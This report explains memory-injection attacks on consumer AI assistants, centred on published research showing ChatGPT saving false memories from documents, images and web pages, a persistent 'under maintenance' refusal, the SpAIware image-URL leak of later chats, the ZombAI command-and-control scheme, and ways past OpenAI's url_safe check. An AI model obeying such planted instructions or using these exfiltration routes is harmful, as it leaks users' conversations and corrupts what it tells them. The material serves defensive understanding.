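# Memory-injection attacks on consumer AI assistants

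## How assistants remember, and how outside text reaches the memory

Memory injection is an attack on AI assistants in which a stranger's text changes what the assistant stores about its user. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Copilot (Microsoft) and Claude (Anthropic) all keep short notes about their users, such as a job, a diet or a preferred style of answer, and read those notes in later conversations. They also read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote. Since 2024 security researchers have shown that a sentence in such a document can make an assistant save a note, and that the note continues to affect its answers after the user has closed the document.

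In this report, a saved memory is a short note about the user that an assistant stores and places in later conversations. A memory write is any act that adds, changes or deletes such a note, whether it comes from the model, the user or a forged request. A write counts as memory injection when someone other than the user chose its content and the user did not knowingly approve it. Microsoft's security researchers prefer the term "memory poisoning", which is also the name in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

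### Notes and profiles

The language model inside an assistant retains nothing from one chat to the next. Before each answer, it reads a text called its context, which contains the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and anything the assistant has fetched from the web or the user's accounts. To provide memory, software around the model stores text and copies some of it into the context of later conversations.

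In the older method, the model adds to the memory store through a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as searching the web or saving a note. Soon after ChatGPT gained memory, the security blog Embrace the Red retrieved the assistant's system prompt and found a tool called "bio", as described in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*. When a user mentions liking cookies and asks ChatGPT to remember it, the model sends that fact to bio, which stores it, and "Memory updated" appears above the reply. The user doesn't need a fixed command. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how the feature developed, adds that ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Anyone who can add text to what the model reads can supply such a cue.

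Gemini's equivalent is saved information, which a user types into a settings page or tells Gemini in a chat. Google's help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, includes examples of both a rule ("Always give me vegetarian recipes") and a fact (that the user owns no car). Microsoft says Copilot's memory also holds both preferences and rules such as always answering formally. Because these memories are meant to contain instructions, a planted instruction does not look out of place. Some coding assistants keep similar notes in files on the programmer's machine.

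In the newer method, the assistant saves memories without the user asking. Since 2025, OpenAI has run a background process it calls "dreaming", which goes through users' past chats and compiles what seems useful. Gemini draws what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls "personalized insights" from earlier conversations. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, automatically saves key information from chats, according to Microsoft's help pages. Microsoft says Copilot also merges related notes and updates old ones by itself.

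Memory now also draws on more than chats. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists its sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Anyone who knows a user's Gmail address can send text to that inbox.

Two of the vendors have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI now labels the explicit list of notes "legacy" and favours a summary that it revises continually. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing a summary that Claude rebuilt every 24 hours with separate topics that Claude saves during the chat. When an assistant writes notes mid-chat, an attacker needs only one successful tool call to plant one. A background summary gives the attacker no such moment to target, but it also leaves no obvious point at which a user could see a notice and object.

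### Launches and defaults

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, and dates its launch to April of that year. ChatGPT began using past chats in general on 10 April 2025, according to a notice on the company's forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025). The technology site Thurrott reported that the current system began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026.

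Google first offered saved information in Gemini to subscribers, then extended it to free users in early 2025 (Android Central, *Gemini's free version now supports saved info for personalized responses*). Gemini began using past chats automatically on 13 August 2025 (9to5Google, 2025). That feature reached free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026) and British users in April.

Microsoft scheduled the two kinds of memory for release more than a year apart. It planned the general release of saved memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot for July 2025, and later told administrators that personalisation from chat history, postponed from January, would be widely released between mid-September and late October 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* introduced memory for business customers in September 2025. Anthropic extended it to all Claude users in March 2026, according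 to a guide from Syracuse University.

Memory is on by default in most of these products. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the setting as on for Free, Pro and Max accounts and off for Team and Enterprise. Google described Gemini's use of past chats as on by default in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* in 2025 and again in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* in April 2026. Users must opt in separately to let Gemini use Gmail, Photos and other Google apps for personalisation. According to Google's instructions of March 2026, that access is then on in each new chat. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the control that permits memory is on by default, and administrators can change it.

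Memory is very probably on by default in ChatGPT, though the evidence is limited. OpenAI's help article explains the controls but doesn't state their default settings, except that the new summary is off in two kinds of regulated workspace. Embrace the Red found memory on by default in 2024. *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a guide from AI Toolbox, which sells ChatGPT add-ons, found it on by default in September 2026 on the one account it shows. Microsoft explains how to disable memory for Copilot on personal accounts but doesn't state the default either.

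### How a note enters a new conversation

Embrace the Red found ChatGPT's stored memories at the end of the system prompt, in a section headed "Model Set Context". Each entry had a date, but it was not the date on which ChatGPT had saved the entry, and the blog could not explain what it meant. Under this design, a new chat starts with the memories already in the prompt, next to OpenAI's own instructions. Claude's older daily summary also went into every new chat outside a project.

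Other designs load stored information only when it seems relevant. According to Google's product page, Gemini analyses the user's prompt to decide whether saved information or past chats bear on it. OpenAI now says ChatGPT looks for stored context only when doing so is likely to improve a response. A planted note can affect every chat if it always loads, but if the assistant has to select it, it may have no effect until the user raises its subject. A false entry about hotels, for example, might do nothing until the user next asks about travel.

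In both designs, the model cannot reliably tell a note the user wanted from one a stranger planted, because text in the context carries no dependable mark of its author. "The user prefers brand X" reads the same whether it came from the user or a web page, and if the store keeps only the words, the model cannot recover their source. The page that prompted the note is also absent from the new chat, along with any clues it might have offered. The assistant's designers put saved notes where the user's real wishes belong, which helps the attacker. Microsoft says the assistant treats planted instructions as legitimate user preferences from then on.

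One remedy is to record where each note came from. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, argues for this in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* He also recommends reviewing low-trust notes and letting them expire. ChatGPT does something similar. Below a personalised reply, it may list the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to the reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The list helps users who check a suspicious answer afterwards.

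### Indirect prompt injection

The same uncertainty about who wrote a text arises earlier, when the model decides whether to save anything. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in untrusted content (text or images from a third party), and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. Between two cooking steps, the page's author has hidden a line in white type on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to end its summary with a joke about penguins. The user sees only the recipe, but the model receives the recipe, the hidden line and the user's request in one context. If the summary ends with a penguin joke, the injection has worked. If the line instead asked the assistant to remember that the user is fond of penguins, a successful injection would create a saved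 memory.

Hidden text of this kind takes no special skill to produce, and an assistant may well read it during normal use. For instance, Google tells users of Gemini in Chrome that Gemini might use page content they cannot see.

A strict defence would be for the software to refuse every automatic tool call once outside text has entered the conversation, as Embrace the Red recommended. This would also block ordinary requests, such as when a user shares a travel itinerary written by somebody else and asks the assistant to remember the dates. Vendors have therefore relied on less strict measures, which make attacks less likely but do not rule them out. Microsoft, for example, lists filters for known injection patterns, along with techniques that separate the user's instructions from external content.

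### From entry to effect

Every case in the following sections runs through four steps: entry, memory write, recall and effect.

Entry is the point at which the stranger's text reaches the assistant. The text may be in a page, email or file that the assistant processes, as with the soup recipe. Microsoft describes two other routes: a link that opens an assistant with a prompt already typed in, and a prompt that someone persuades the user to copy and paste. Neither is strictly indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in the user's own input box, where there is even less to distinguish it from the user's instructions.

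The memory write comes next. The model usually does this with a tool call, but a forged web request can also write to the store without going through the model. Recall happens when a later conversation loads the note. The effect can be a slanted answer, a wrong fact, or an action such as sending data to an outside address.

An attack can fail at any of these points. The model may summarise the page and save nothing. The user may notice "Memory updated" and delete the entry. The assistant may never select the entry, or may load it and answer as it would have anyway. A screenshot of a planted entry in a settings page therefore shows that the second step succeeded, but not the fourth, and success rates are comparable only if the researchers measured them at the same step.

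Memory injection differs from ordinary prompt injection in the delay between writing a memory and recalling it. Ordinary prompt injection typically loses its effect when the conversation ends, Kasabji told IT Pro, whereas a planted fact may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. By then the user is unlikely to connect a strange answer with a web page from last month.

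Removing a memory is also awkward. Deleting the chat in which ChatGPT saved a note does not necessarily delete the note. OpenAI tells users who want to clear a piece of information fully to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then remove the information from everywhere else it appears, including files and connected apps. The memory summary, which users would probably check first, may omit details. Anthropic says Claude's newer notes also remain after the chat that produced them is deleted, although under the older daily summary, a deleted conversation was removed from memory. Users who know to look for individual notes can still delete them by hand.

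### What a planted entry can damage

Security engineers classify harm to a system by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means that the data are correct and nobody has tampered with them. Availability means that users can reach the system and its data when they need them.

A false memory entry compromises the integrity of both the store and the answers that draw on it. Microsoft gives the example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The button contained a hidden instruction naming one firm as the best, so the assistant recommends that firm, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Microsoft made up the story, including the size of the loss, but the mechanism is real. The injected entry doesn't have to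 be obviously false, and a mild preference for one source would be harder to spot than a wrong birthday.

A planted entry can threaten confidentiality by instructing the assistant to pass information on. One target is the stored notes, whose sensitivity varies by vendor. Google says Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when Memory is on. Anthropic keeps health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in, and excludes government ID numbers altogether. Such limits protect the stored notes but do little against an instruction to send out each new message, because that would capture whatever the user types next, even if the assistant would never have saved it.

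Attacks on availability are the crudest of the three. In 2024, the blog Embrace the Red reported that a simple injection could delete all of a user's ChatGPT memories. It also reported that an attack could add dozens of false memories at once, enough to bury the real ones in a short list. The blog asked for a limit on how many memories ChatGPT could add at once and for user confirmation before any mass deletion.

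## False memories planted in ChatGPT in 2024

On 29 April 2024, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's memory to all Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea. Within weeks Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, had used text from outside a chat to write false entries into ChatGPT's memory. Futurism dates his post about the attack to May. He tried placing the text in a document opened through a connected app, an uploaded image and a web page. All three eventually produced saved memories, though the web page took some work.

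### A document and an image

Connected apps, which were new at the time, let a user bring a file from Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive into a conversation. Rehberger wrote a Google Doc with a bulleted list of false statements and an undisguised instruction to remember them. When he referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a memory.

Rehberger planted obviously false memories in ChatGPT. According to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, they said that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat. Rehberger then started a new conversation, and ChatGPT recalled the memories and used them. The demonstration therefore covers both the planting of the memories and their effect on a later chat, although Embrace the Red provides only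 one screenshot of that chat.

In the written walk-through, the document contained only the visible instructions, so a victim who opened it would see at once that something was wrong. Rehberger also recorded a video of a more realistic version, in which he hid the injection inside a longer document and ChatGPT saved more entries.

The image attack was older, and it was the first he got working. When the user uploads a picture and asks ChatGPT to analyse it, the model follows instructions in the picture, one of which leads it to save a memory. VentureBeat tried the new memory feature and found that ChatGPT would remember text but not images. That limit doesn't prevent the attack, because the picture only has to get ChatGPT to store a sentence.

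In both cases the damage stays within one account, because ChatGPT stores memories separately for each user. The attack therefore can't corrupt a memory shared by all users, a possibility raised by some commenters on Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024). An attacker has to reach each victim, though one public file or page could reach many.

### The browsing tool

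Rehberger kept prompt injections on his own web server, and a year earlier such pages had easily manipulated ChatGPT through its browsing tool. This time ChatGPT fetched a page but did not call the memory tool. He suspected that OpenAI had added a defence without announcing it, and he tried to work out what it was.

The fix could have been a strict block on tool calls in the software around the model, which would work regardless of what the page contained. Alternatively, the model might have become better at recognising suspicious instructions, or OpenAI might have added a second model to check for them. A page with different wording might get past either of these defences.

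Rehberger found two methods that worked. He had noticed that ChatGPT quite often followed instructions on a web page to create an image, so for one method he combined such an instruction with another to remember that the user liked ice cream and cookies. ChatGPT followed both. By his account, this worked "at least 2-3 times", but not reliably.

His other method delayed the memory write. The page planted an instruction for ChatGPT to carry out in a later turn, when the user typed a particular word or gave some other signal. Rehberger had already described this technique, delayed tool invocation, for Google's Gemini. It worked a few times against ChatGPT, but he called it flaky.

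The methods worked unreliably, but neither would have worked at all if software had blocked every tool call after browsing. Rehberger therefore concluded that the restriction probably operated only at the level of the language model. However, he could not see OpenAI's code, and a narrow rule against saving a memory directly after reading a page might also have explained his results up to that point.

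His next post on Embrace the Red, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, made that explanation much less likely. In it, he published web pages that made ChatGPT add or delete memories, and reported that they worked "close to 100%" of the time. The page for adding memories sometimes failed if the account already held some, so he supplied another version that worked better in that case. He needed only minor wording changes, such as presenting the task as a challenge, and did not use special control characters or an automated search for phrases that confuse the model.

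A third web page had ChatGPT draw a picture based on the user's stored memories, so the page's author could influence how ChatGPT used old memories as well as create new ones. Rehberger attributed this to the website's text, the user's messages and the system prompt with its memories all being within the same trust boundary, with no barrier between the trustworthy text and the rest.

Rehberger proposed a defense based on taint tracking. Software would mark data from outside sources as untrusted, keep the mark attached throughout the conversation, and use it to determine which tools the model could call. Ordinary code would enforce this rule, so an attacker couldn't override it through the wording of a page. Rehberger noted a remaining risk that the model might call a tool at random, without anyone asking.

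OpenAI already let people who built custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added functions, flag an action as consequential. ChatGPT then had to get the user's confirmation before running it. The built-in memory tool had no such step because, according to Rehberger (2024) in *Trust No AI*, OpenAI decided that saving a memory did not require one. The company closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability.

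He was puzzled that OpenAI had made browsing somewhat harder to exploit, yet he found no defence for images and connected documents, which carry the same kind of text to the same model. OpenAI later gave browsing to a separate model with no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that a web page could still plant a memory after this change.

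### Mass additions and deletion

Rehberger added dozens of false memories at once, and the user did not have to do anything between the first entry and the last. Adding that many makes cleanup harder. A user can delete a single strange entry, but someone who finds forty new ones has to decide which to keep and could miss a few false ones that seem plausible.

The follow-up post showed that a single web page could erase every memory in the account, with no more effort than planting a false one. Unlike a false entry, deletion leaves nothing for the user to find, which helps the attacker. A user who opens the settings afterwards sees only an empty list, with no indication of what it held. Someone who relied on ChatGPT to remember a dietary restriction might notice the loss only when it suggested an unsuitable recipe.

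Recovery may be easier now. OpenAI says the controls for saved memories can include version history, depending on the user's plan and platform. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but it does not offer them to users as a backup.

### A stored refusal

A planted memory can make ChatGPT useless, a more severe effect than deleting its memories. In *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, another 2024 post on Embrace the Red, Rehberger planted a memory saying that the user liked every question to be answered with an apology that ChatGPT was under maintenance. He reported that ChatGPT then gave that answer to every request, both in the original chat and in new ones.

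A denial-of-service attack stops people from using a service. Usually the attacker floods the service with traffic, and it recovers when the traffic stops. Here one document or web page was enough, and the fault lasted until the user removed the memory entry. Rehberger described this attack as the first memory attack to cause a persistent denial of service.

*Trust No AI* compares this attack with an earlier one, in which an email contained instructions that made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it. The Copilot user lost only the summary of that email, whereas the ChatGPT user could no longer use the assistant, because ChatGPT had stored the refusal as if it were the user's own preference.

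Rehberger phrased the entry as a preference, a kind of information ChatGPT's memory is meant to hold. In one published version, he also disguised the sentence on the page by putting each letter on its own line, and the model still read it.

A user who knows where to look can easily fix the problem by deleting the suspicious memory or turning memory off. But the message imitates a fault on OpenAI's side, so a user who believes it will probably wait for the service to come back. *Trust No AI* also describes a more serious use of the same weakness, in which a stored instruction makes ChatGPT send later conversations to an attacker.

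### The "Memory updated" notice

Users' main protection against these attacks was the "Memory updated" notice above ChatGPT's reply. OpenAI had introduced it on 29 April 2024, after feedback from an earlier test, so it was already in place when Rehberger published his demonstrations. A user could hover over the notice and click "Manage memories" to see what ChatGPT had stored.

The notice worked as designed and appeared in both the Google Doc attack and the maintenance attack. Rehberger's main advice to users was to watch for it and inspect the change each time, which would have let them catch both attacks.

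One weakness of the notice as a safeguard is that it appears only after ChatGPT has saved the memory, so a user who misses it has in effect accepted the entry. It also looks the same whether the user or a web page prompted the change. A user who has just asked for a summary of a long document is likely to read the summary and pay little attention to the notice above it.

A larger problem is that ChatGPT routinely saves information without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the donated chat histories of 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. They found 2,050 memory updates across 65 of the users, about 32 each. Only 84 of the updates (4%) followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "store". In conversations with at least one update, ChatGPT updated its memory after roughly one message in eleven.

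Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same pattern among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests to save a memory in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still classed more than 95% of memory entries as automatic. Neither study looked for attacks, and an automatic save is not necessarily unwelcome. But an unrequested "Memory updated" notice was normal, and a user who inspected every one would nearly always find something harmless, so most people would stop checking.

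Users who inspect their saved memories may also be unable to tell whether an attacker planted one. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the memories to be directly grounded in what the user had written, so a user might not recognise some of the others even though no attacker was involved. The notice that memory has been updated may also be wrong. In *GPT Memory Bug*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had reported an updated memory when the settings page showed nothing saved. This is a single report, and there is no sign that the fault was common.

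Asking for approval before every save would let users reject a false memory before it is stored, but at these rates the prompts would interrupt people constantly, and they would learn to click "yes" out of habit. Rehberger proposed asking only before dangerous operations and when untrusted content was already in the chat. This would produce far fewer prompts, and they would appear when they are most useful.

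The notice matters less now that ChatGPT compiles much of its memory in the background, and OpenAI's current help article does not mention the notice. The article does say that temporary chats neither create nor update memories. As a precaution, a user who wants a summary of a stranger's document can open it in a temporary chat, as long as they don't save the chat afterwards, which would turn it into a regular conversation.

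### How common the attack was

Rehberger's posts show that memory injection was possible through ordinary use of ChatGPT as OpenAI shipped it. One working example is enough to show this. He warned that ChatGPT sometimes calls tools at random, so a single unexplained memory might not be evidence of injection, but chance is not a credible explanation for a list of memories that matches the bullet points in a document.

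His posts contain much less information about reliability. He doesn't list his attempts, so "2-3 times" could mean three successes in four tries or in forty, and the number of trials behind "close to 100%" is unknown. A low success rate would be hard to interpret anyway. The browsing attack became reliable between one post and the next because he found better wording, so the early result mostly reflected how long he had been trying.

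The demonstrations don't show how many users encountered such an attack, which depends on how many people plant instructions and how often users bring them into ChatGPT. Rehberger planted his own instructions, and PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT’s Memories with Prompt Injection* labels the case an "exercise". Fewer people were exposed in May 2024 than later, because OpenAI did not announce memory for free users generally until September. Microsoft (2026) did find real attempts by a different route, counting more than 50 memory-planting prompts from 31 companies, all delivered through links.

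*Hidden in Memory*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often documents, web pages and code repositories make assistants store a fabricated memory about the user. Promptfoo, which maintains a database of such attacks, reports that the highest rate in the paper was 99.8%, for GPT-5.5. It cautions that this figure comes from controlled tests and has not been independently verified as a rate in real use.

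## SpAIware: a stored instruction that leaks every later chat

The false memories that Johann Rehberger planted in May 2024 changed what ChatGPT told its user but sent no data to anyone. A month later, he showed OpenAI a planted memory that made the ChatGPT app for macOS copy the user's conversations to his server, including conversations the user had not yet started. He presented the attack at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference, on 20 September 2024, about a week after OpenAI released a fix. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* is his account of the attack, which combined memory injection with an older weakness in how chat apps display pictures.

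### How a picture carries text out

ChatGPT formats its replies in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes a reference containing the image's web address. The app then requests the image from that address and displays it without the user clicking anything.

A web address can include extra data for the server after a question mark, and websites commonly log the full addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Suppose an injected instruction makes the model write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with the user's email address added to the end. When the app requests the image, it sends the email address too, and the attacker can read it in the server's log even if the server returns no image.

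Rehberger found this flaw in Bing Chat, Claude, Google Bard, NotebookLM, GitHub Copilot Chat and Discord, among other AI products, and called it one of the most common security vulnerabilities in AI applications. He reported it to OpenAI in April 2023. He also told Microsoft, which fixed Bing Chat that May with a Content-Security-Policy, a browser-enforced rule that limits which sites a page can load images from, regardless of what the model writes.

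### The url_safe check

ChatGPT remained vulnerable to the attack until December 2023. Rehberger demonstrated it live the day before he noticed a fix, using a custom GPT that sent him a consenting victim's conversation. The fix was a check called url_safe, which he examined in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. When a reply contained an image, ChatGPT's web app first sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, and did not request the image if the server classified the address as unsafe.

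OpenAI did not publish the criteria for this check. The security firm Imperva tested it with various addresses and inferred that it mostly looked for the address in text the user had supplied, including custom instructions. Such a rule makes sense because an address already in the conversation can't contain anything the model has just added. According to Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, the check also accepted domain names with nothing after them and applied looser rules to a few large domains. It accepted any address on OpenAI's own domain.

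Small leaks were still possible. Rehberger set up one image address for each letter and digit, and 9 of the 36 passed, which was enough to send "hi" to his server in two requests. He couldn't see why the address for "a" passed while the one for "d" failed. Imperva did better by listing such addresses in the custom instructions, so that all of them were already part of the conversation. The stolen text was then encoded in which addresses ChatGPT requested and in what order. This was slow, and Imperva concluded that stealing large amounts of text unnoticed had become much harder.

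In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), the computer scientist Gregory Schwartzman used the same idea against ChatGPT's browsing tool, which would open only addresses that appeared in the prompt. In one demonstration, a long piece of code hid a list of addresses, one for each age band, and ChatGPT opened the one that matched the user's age. A second demonstration sent a postal code digit by digit. ChatGPT would open no more than ten addresses per prompt, which limited this method to ten characters.

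Schwartzman also realized that one injection could tell ChatGPT to store the user's age in memory whenever it came up, and that another, perhaps a month later, could make ChatGPT send it out. His scheme required the victim to paste in hostile text twice, while SpAIware needed only one injection. SpAIware could also send whole messages, because the Mac app did not run the check at all.

### Why the apps stayed exposed

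An OpenAI server checked whether an address was safe, but each app (client) had to send a request to url_safe to get the result. If a client's developers had not added that request, the client loaded any image the model referred to.

In December 2023 the web app made the request, but the iOS version that Rehberger checked did not, and he thought the Android app was probably exposed too. He warned that OpenAI would have to repeat the fix in every client, and suggested running the check on the server to cover them all. He guessed that OpenAI had put it in the client for speed, so that a reply could appear on screen while the model was still generating it.

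A 2023 post on Simon Willison's Weblog, also titled *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the measure "half-baked" and pointed to the unprotected iOS app. The problem spread in 2024, as Rehberger had warned, when OpenAI released its new macOS app without the check. He reported that the Android app lacked it too. More than a year after his first report, the original image leak still worked in the phone and Mac apps.

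### From one chat to all of them

On its own, the image leak ended with the conversation, like an ordinary prompt injection. To steal more data, an attacker had to get the user to open another malicious page.

Saving the leaking instruction as a memory removed this limit. Rehberger had already shown that a web page could make ChatGPT store false information. For SpAIware, the page made it store an instruction to add an image to its replies and put the user's data in the image's address. ChatGPT then loaded that instruction into every new chat.

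According to Rehberger's post, the user only had to analyse an untrusted document or open an untrusted website with ChatGPT. An Ars Technica passage quoted by Schneier on Security instead describes a link to a malicious image, after which the app sent out a verbatim copy of everything the user and ChatGPT wrote. Rehberger had used both text and images to write memories in May, so either account is plausible.

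His injected text stopped working in July 2024. He found another version that worked and used it in the published video. He doesn't say what had changed, but if OpenAI had trained the model to refuse the first version, that training didn't block the second.

### One message, from the keyboard to the server log

In a hypothetical case, a user's ChatGPT memory already holds the planted instruction. She opens a new chat in the unpatched Mac app and types, "My rent is late. How do I ask my landlord for two more weeks?"

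The app sends her question to OpenAI's servers, where the model processes it together with her saved memories and writes sensible advice about landlords. Following the instruction in the planted memory, it also writes an image reference. The image's address begins with the name of the attacker's server and ends with her question, with codes in place of the spaces.

When the reply arrives on her Mac, the app displays the advice and requests the picture without checking its address. The web app would first have checked the address with url_safe, which would very probably have rejected it. The attacker's server logs the requested address, which contains her question about the rent.

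She sees nothing unusual. The image was visible in an early version of the demonstration, but Rehberger made it invisible in the final video, so only the advice appeared on screen. The attack can send out ChatGPT's answers the same way it sends her questions. When she writes her next message, the model reads the planted memory again and builds a new address.

Starting a new chat does not help her, because the memory loads there too. Deleting the chat in which ChatGPT read the hostile page does not remove the memory. ChatGPT stores memories with the account, not on the Mac, so it could presumably have saved the instruction while she was using it in a web browser, where url_safe was working, and leaked her data only when she later opened the Mac app.

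The attack depends on the model following the planted instruction again at every turn, and needs neither malicious software on her computer nor a stolen password. Rehberger's video shows his server receiving the conversation, but he published no count of how often ChatGPT skipped or garbled a message. "Every later chat" therefore describes what the instruction was meant to do and what the video shows, not a measured rate. Some gaps would matter little to an attacker, since even a partial copy of someone's conversations over several months would reveal a great deal.

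### What version 1.2024.247 fixed

OpenAI closed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, released in September 2024. The app now used url_safe, so it no longer loaded an image from the attacker's server when the model referred to one. Rehberger later wrote that the September fix also covered iOS, but he did not mention Android.

OpenAI's fix did not stop an attacker from writing to memory. Rehberger wrote in his post that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store any memory the attacker chose. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* therefore described the fix as partial.

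Updating the app would not have removed an instruction already stored in a user's memory. The instruction would have continued to load, although its image requests would now have failed. Rehberger advised users to update the app and also to review their memories and delete anything suspicious. Deletion mattered because a leftover instruction could become dangerous again if an attacker found a way past url_safe, and Rehberger demonstrated one a few months later.

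### Fetching new orders

A SpAIware memory gives ChatGPT the same instructions until someone deletes it. Rehberger noted in September that a memory could also make ChatGPT fetch updated instructions from a server. He built such a system, showed it at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024 and described it in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. He called a ChatGPT account controlled this way a "ZombAI".

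It was modeled on command and control, the method criminals use to direct computers they have already infected. Each infected machine periodically contacts a central server and carries out the commands it finds there. A group of machines controlled this way is called a botnet.

Rehberger's attack began with a GitHub issue, a page where programmers discuss a bug or request in a software project. When the user asked ChatGPT to open the page, text on it made ChatGPT save a memory. The memory was an instruction to visit another page at certain moments and follow the instructions there without mentioning them. Rehberger had planned one visit a day, but for the demonstration he had ChatGPT check for instructions whenever the user began a new conversation or typed a greeting.

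ChatGPT kept copies of web pages it had opened, so a second visit to the same address would have returned the old instructions. Rehberger solved this by having ChatGPT also store a number in its memory. Before each visit, ChatGPT raised the number by one, saved the new value and opened the GitHub issue with that number. Rehberger could then give a new instruction by writing the next issue in the series.

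The first command changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another made ChatGPT draw a picture based on everything it had stored about the user. The picture reflected false claims that earlier commands had planted, including that the user was called Neo. Text on a public page could therefore make ChatGPT write new memories, read old ones and run other tools long after the user had opened the original issue.

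Rehberger claimed that this established "the foundational elements" of a new kind of botnet. He supported the claim by showing successive orders reaching an account he had compromised, but he did not show a network of victims. A ZombAI is weaker than an ordinary infected computer. It looks for orders only during a chat, so it does nothing while the user is away, and it can use only the tools that ChatGPT has. GitHub could also have cut off the orders by removing the issues. Still, a ZombAI gives the attacker a considerable advantage over SpAIware, because the attacker can plant a single memory and decide later what to do with the victim.

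### Getting data past url_safe

Rehberger chose GitHub because url_safe also restricted which sites ChatGPT could browse, and it allowed GitHub. He could use GitHub to send instructions to ChatGPT, but not to retrieve a user's data. ChatGPT could have put the user's text into a GitHub URL, but only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, could have read it in the server logs.

Rehberger needed a site that url_safe accepted, that would take data in an ordinary page or image request, and whose logs he could read. Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, which rents out online file storage, met all three conditions. Every customer's account has an address on the same Microsoft domain, and customers can view the log of requests to their own files. He opened an account, changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it sent data there, and saw the data in his log.

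In this case url_safe worked as designed but still let the data through, because it allowed a domain where anyone could rent space. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* reported another way past the check, through links on Bing, and acknowledged Rehberger's similar work.

Rehberger told OpenAI about the Azure bypass in October 2024. It still worked in 2025, when he used it in a different attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then, ChatGPT had begun placing details of recent conversations in its system prompt. A hostile web page or PDF could make ChatGPT immediately send those details and the user's saved memories to the Azure account. Unlike SpAIware, this attack did not have to plant a memory first, and it took what the user had already said instead of waiting for later chats.

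### The stricter check

OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the change stopped the attacks Rehberger had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI explained the new rule in January 2026. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if a separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing a user's question about her rent would fail this check because the crawler would not have found it. ChatGPT then has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

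The company also explained that a list of trusted sites would not be enough because many reputable websites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted domain can lead to the attacker's server. Rehberger's Azure account shows another problem with such lists, since the data never had to leave the trusted domain.

He called the new rule a significant improvement, with some gaps. An attacker with a large website probably has enough pages in the crawler's records to assign one to each letter and digit, and could then spell out short secrets through the pages ChatGPT opens. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper. The rule also won't help in a product whose developers forget to apply it, which is how the Mac app came to leak. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports a February 2026 test in which ChatGPT still leaked a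 fictitious user's birthday to a server log through its web tool.

### False advice needs no way out

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a reason for concentrating on the outgoing channel. It divides an attack into a source, which is a way to influence the assistant, and a sink, which is an ability an attacker could misuse, such as sending information to a third party. Blocking the source would mean recognising hostile text, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Software can check an address at the sink far more easily. OpenAI adds that most attacks it sees people develop against ChatGPT try to extract secrets from a conversation, so a barrier at the sink covers the most common case.

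The argument holds for data theft. If the address check works, the attacker receives nothing, even if a SpAIware memory stays in the account for years and ChatGPT obeys it in every chat.

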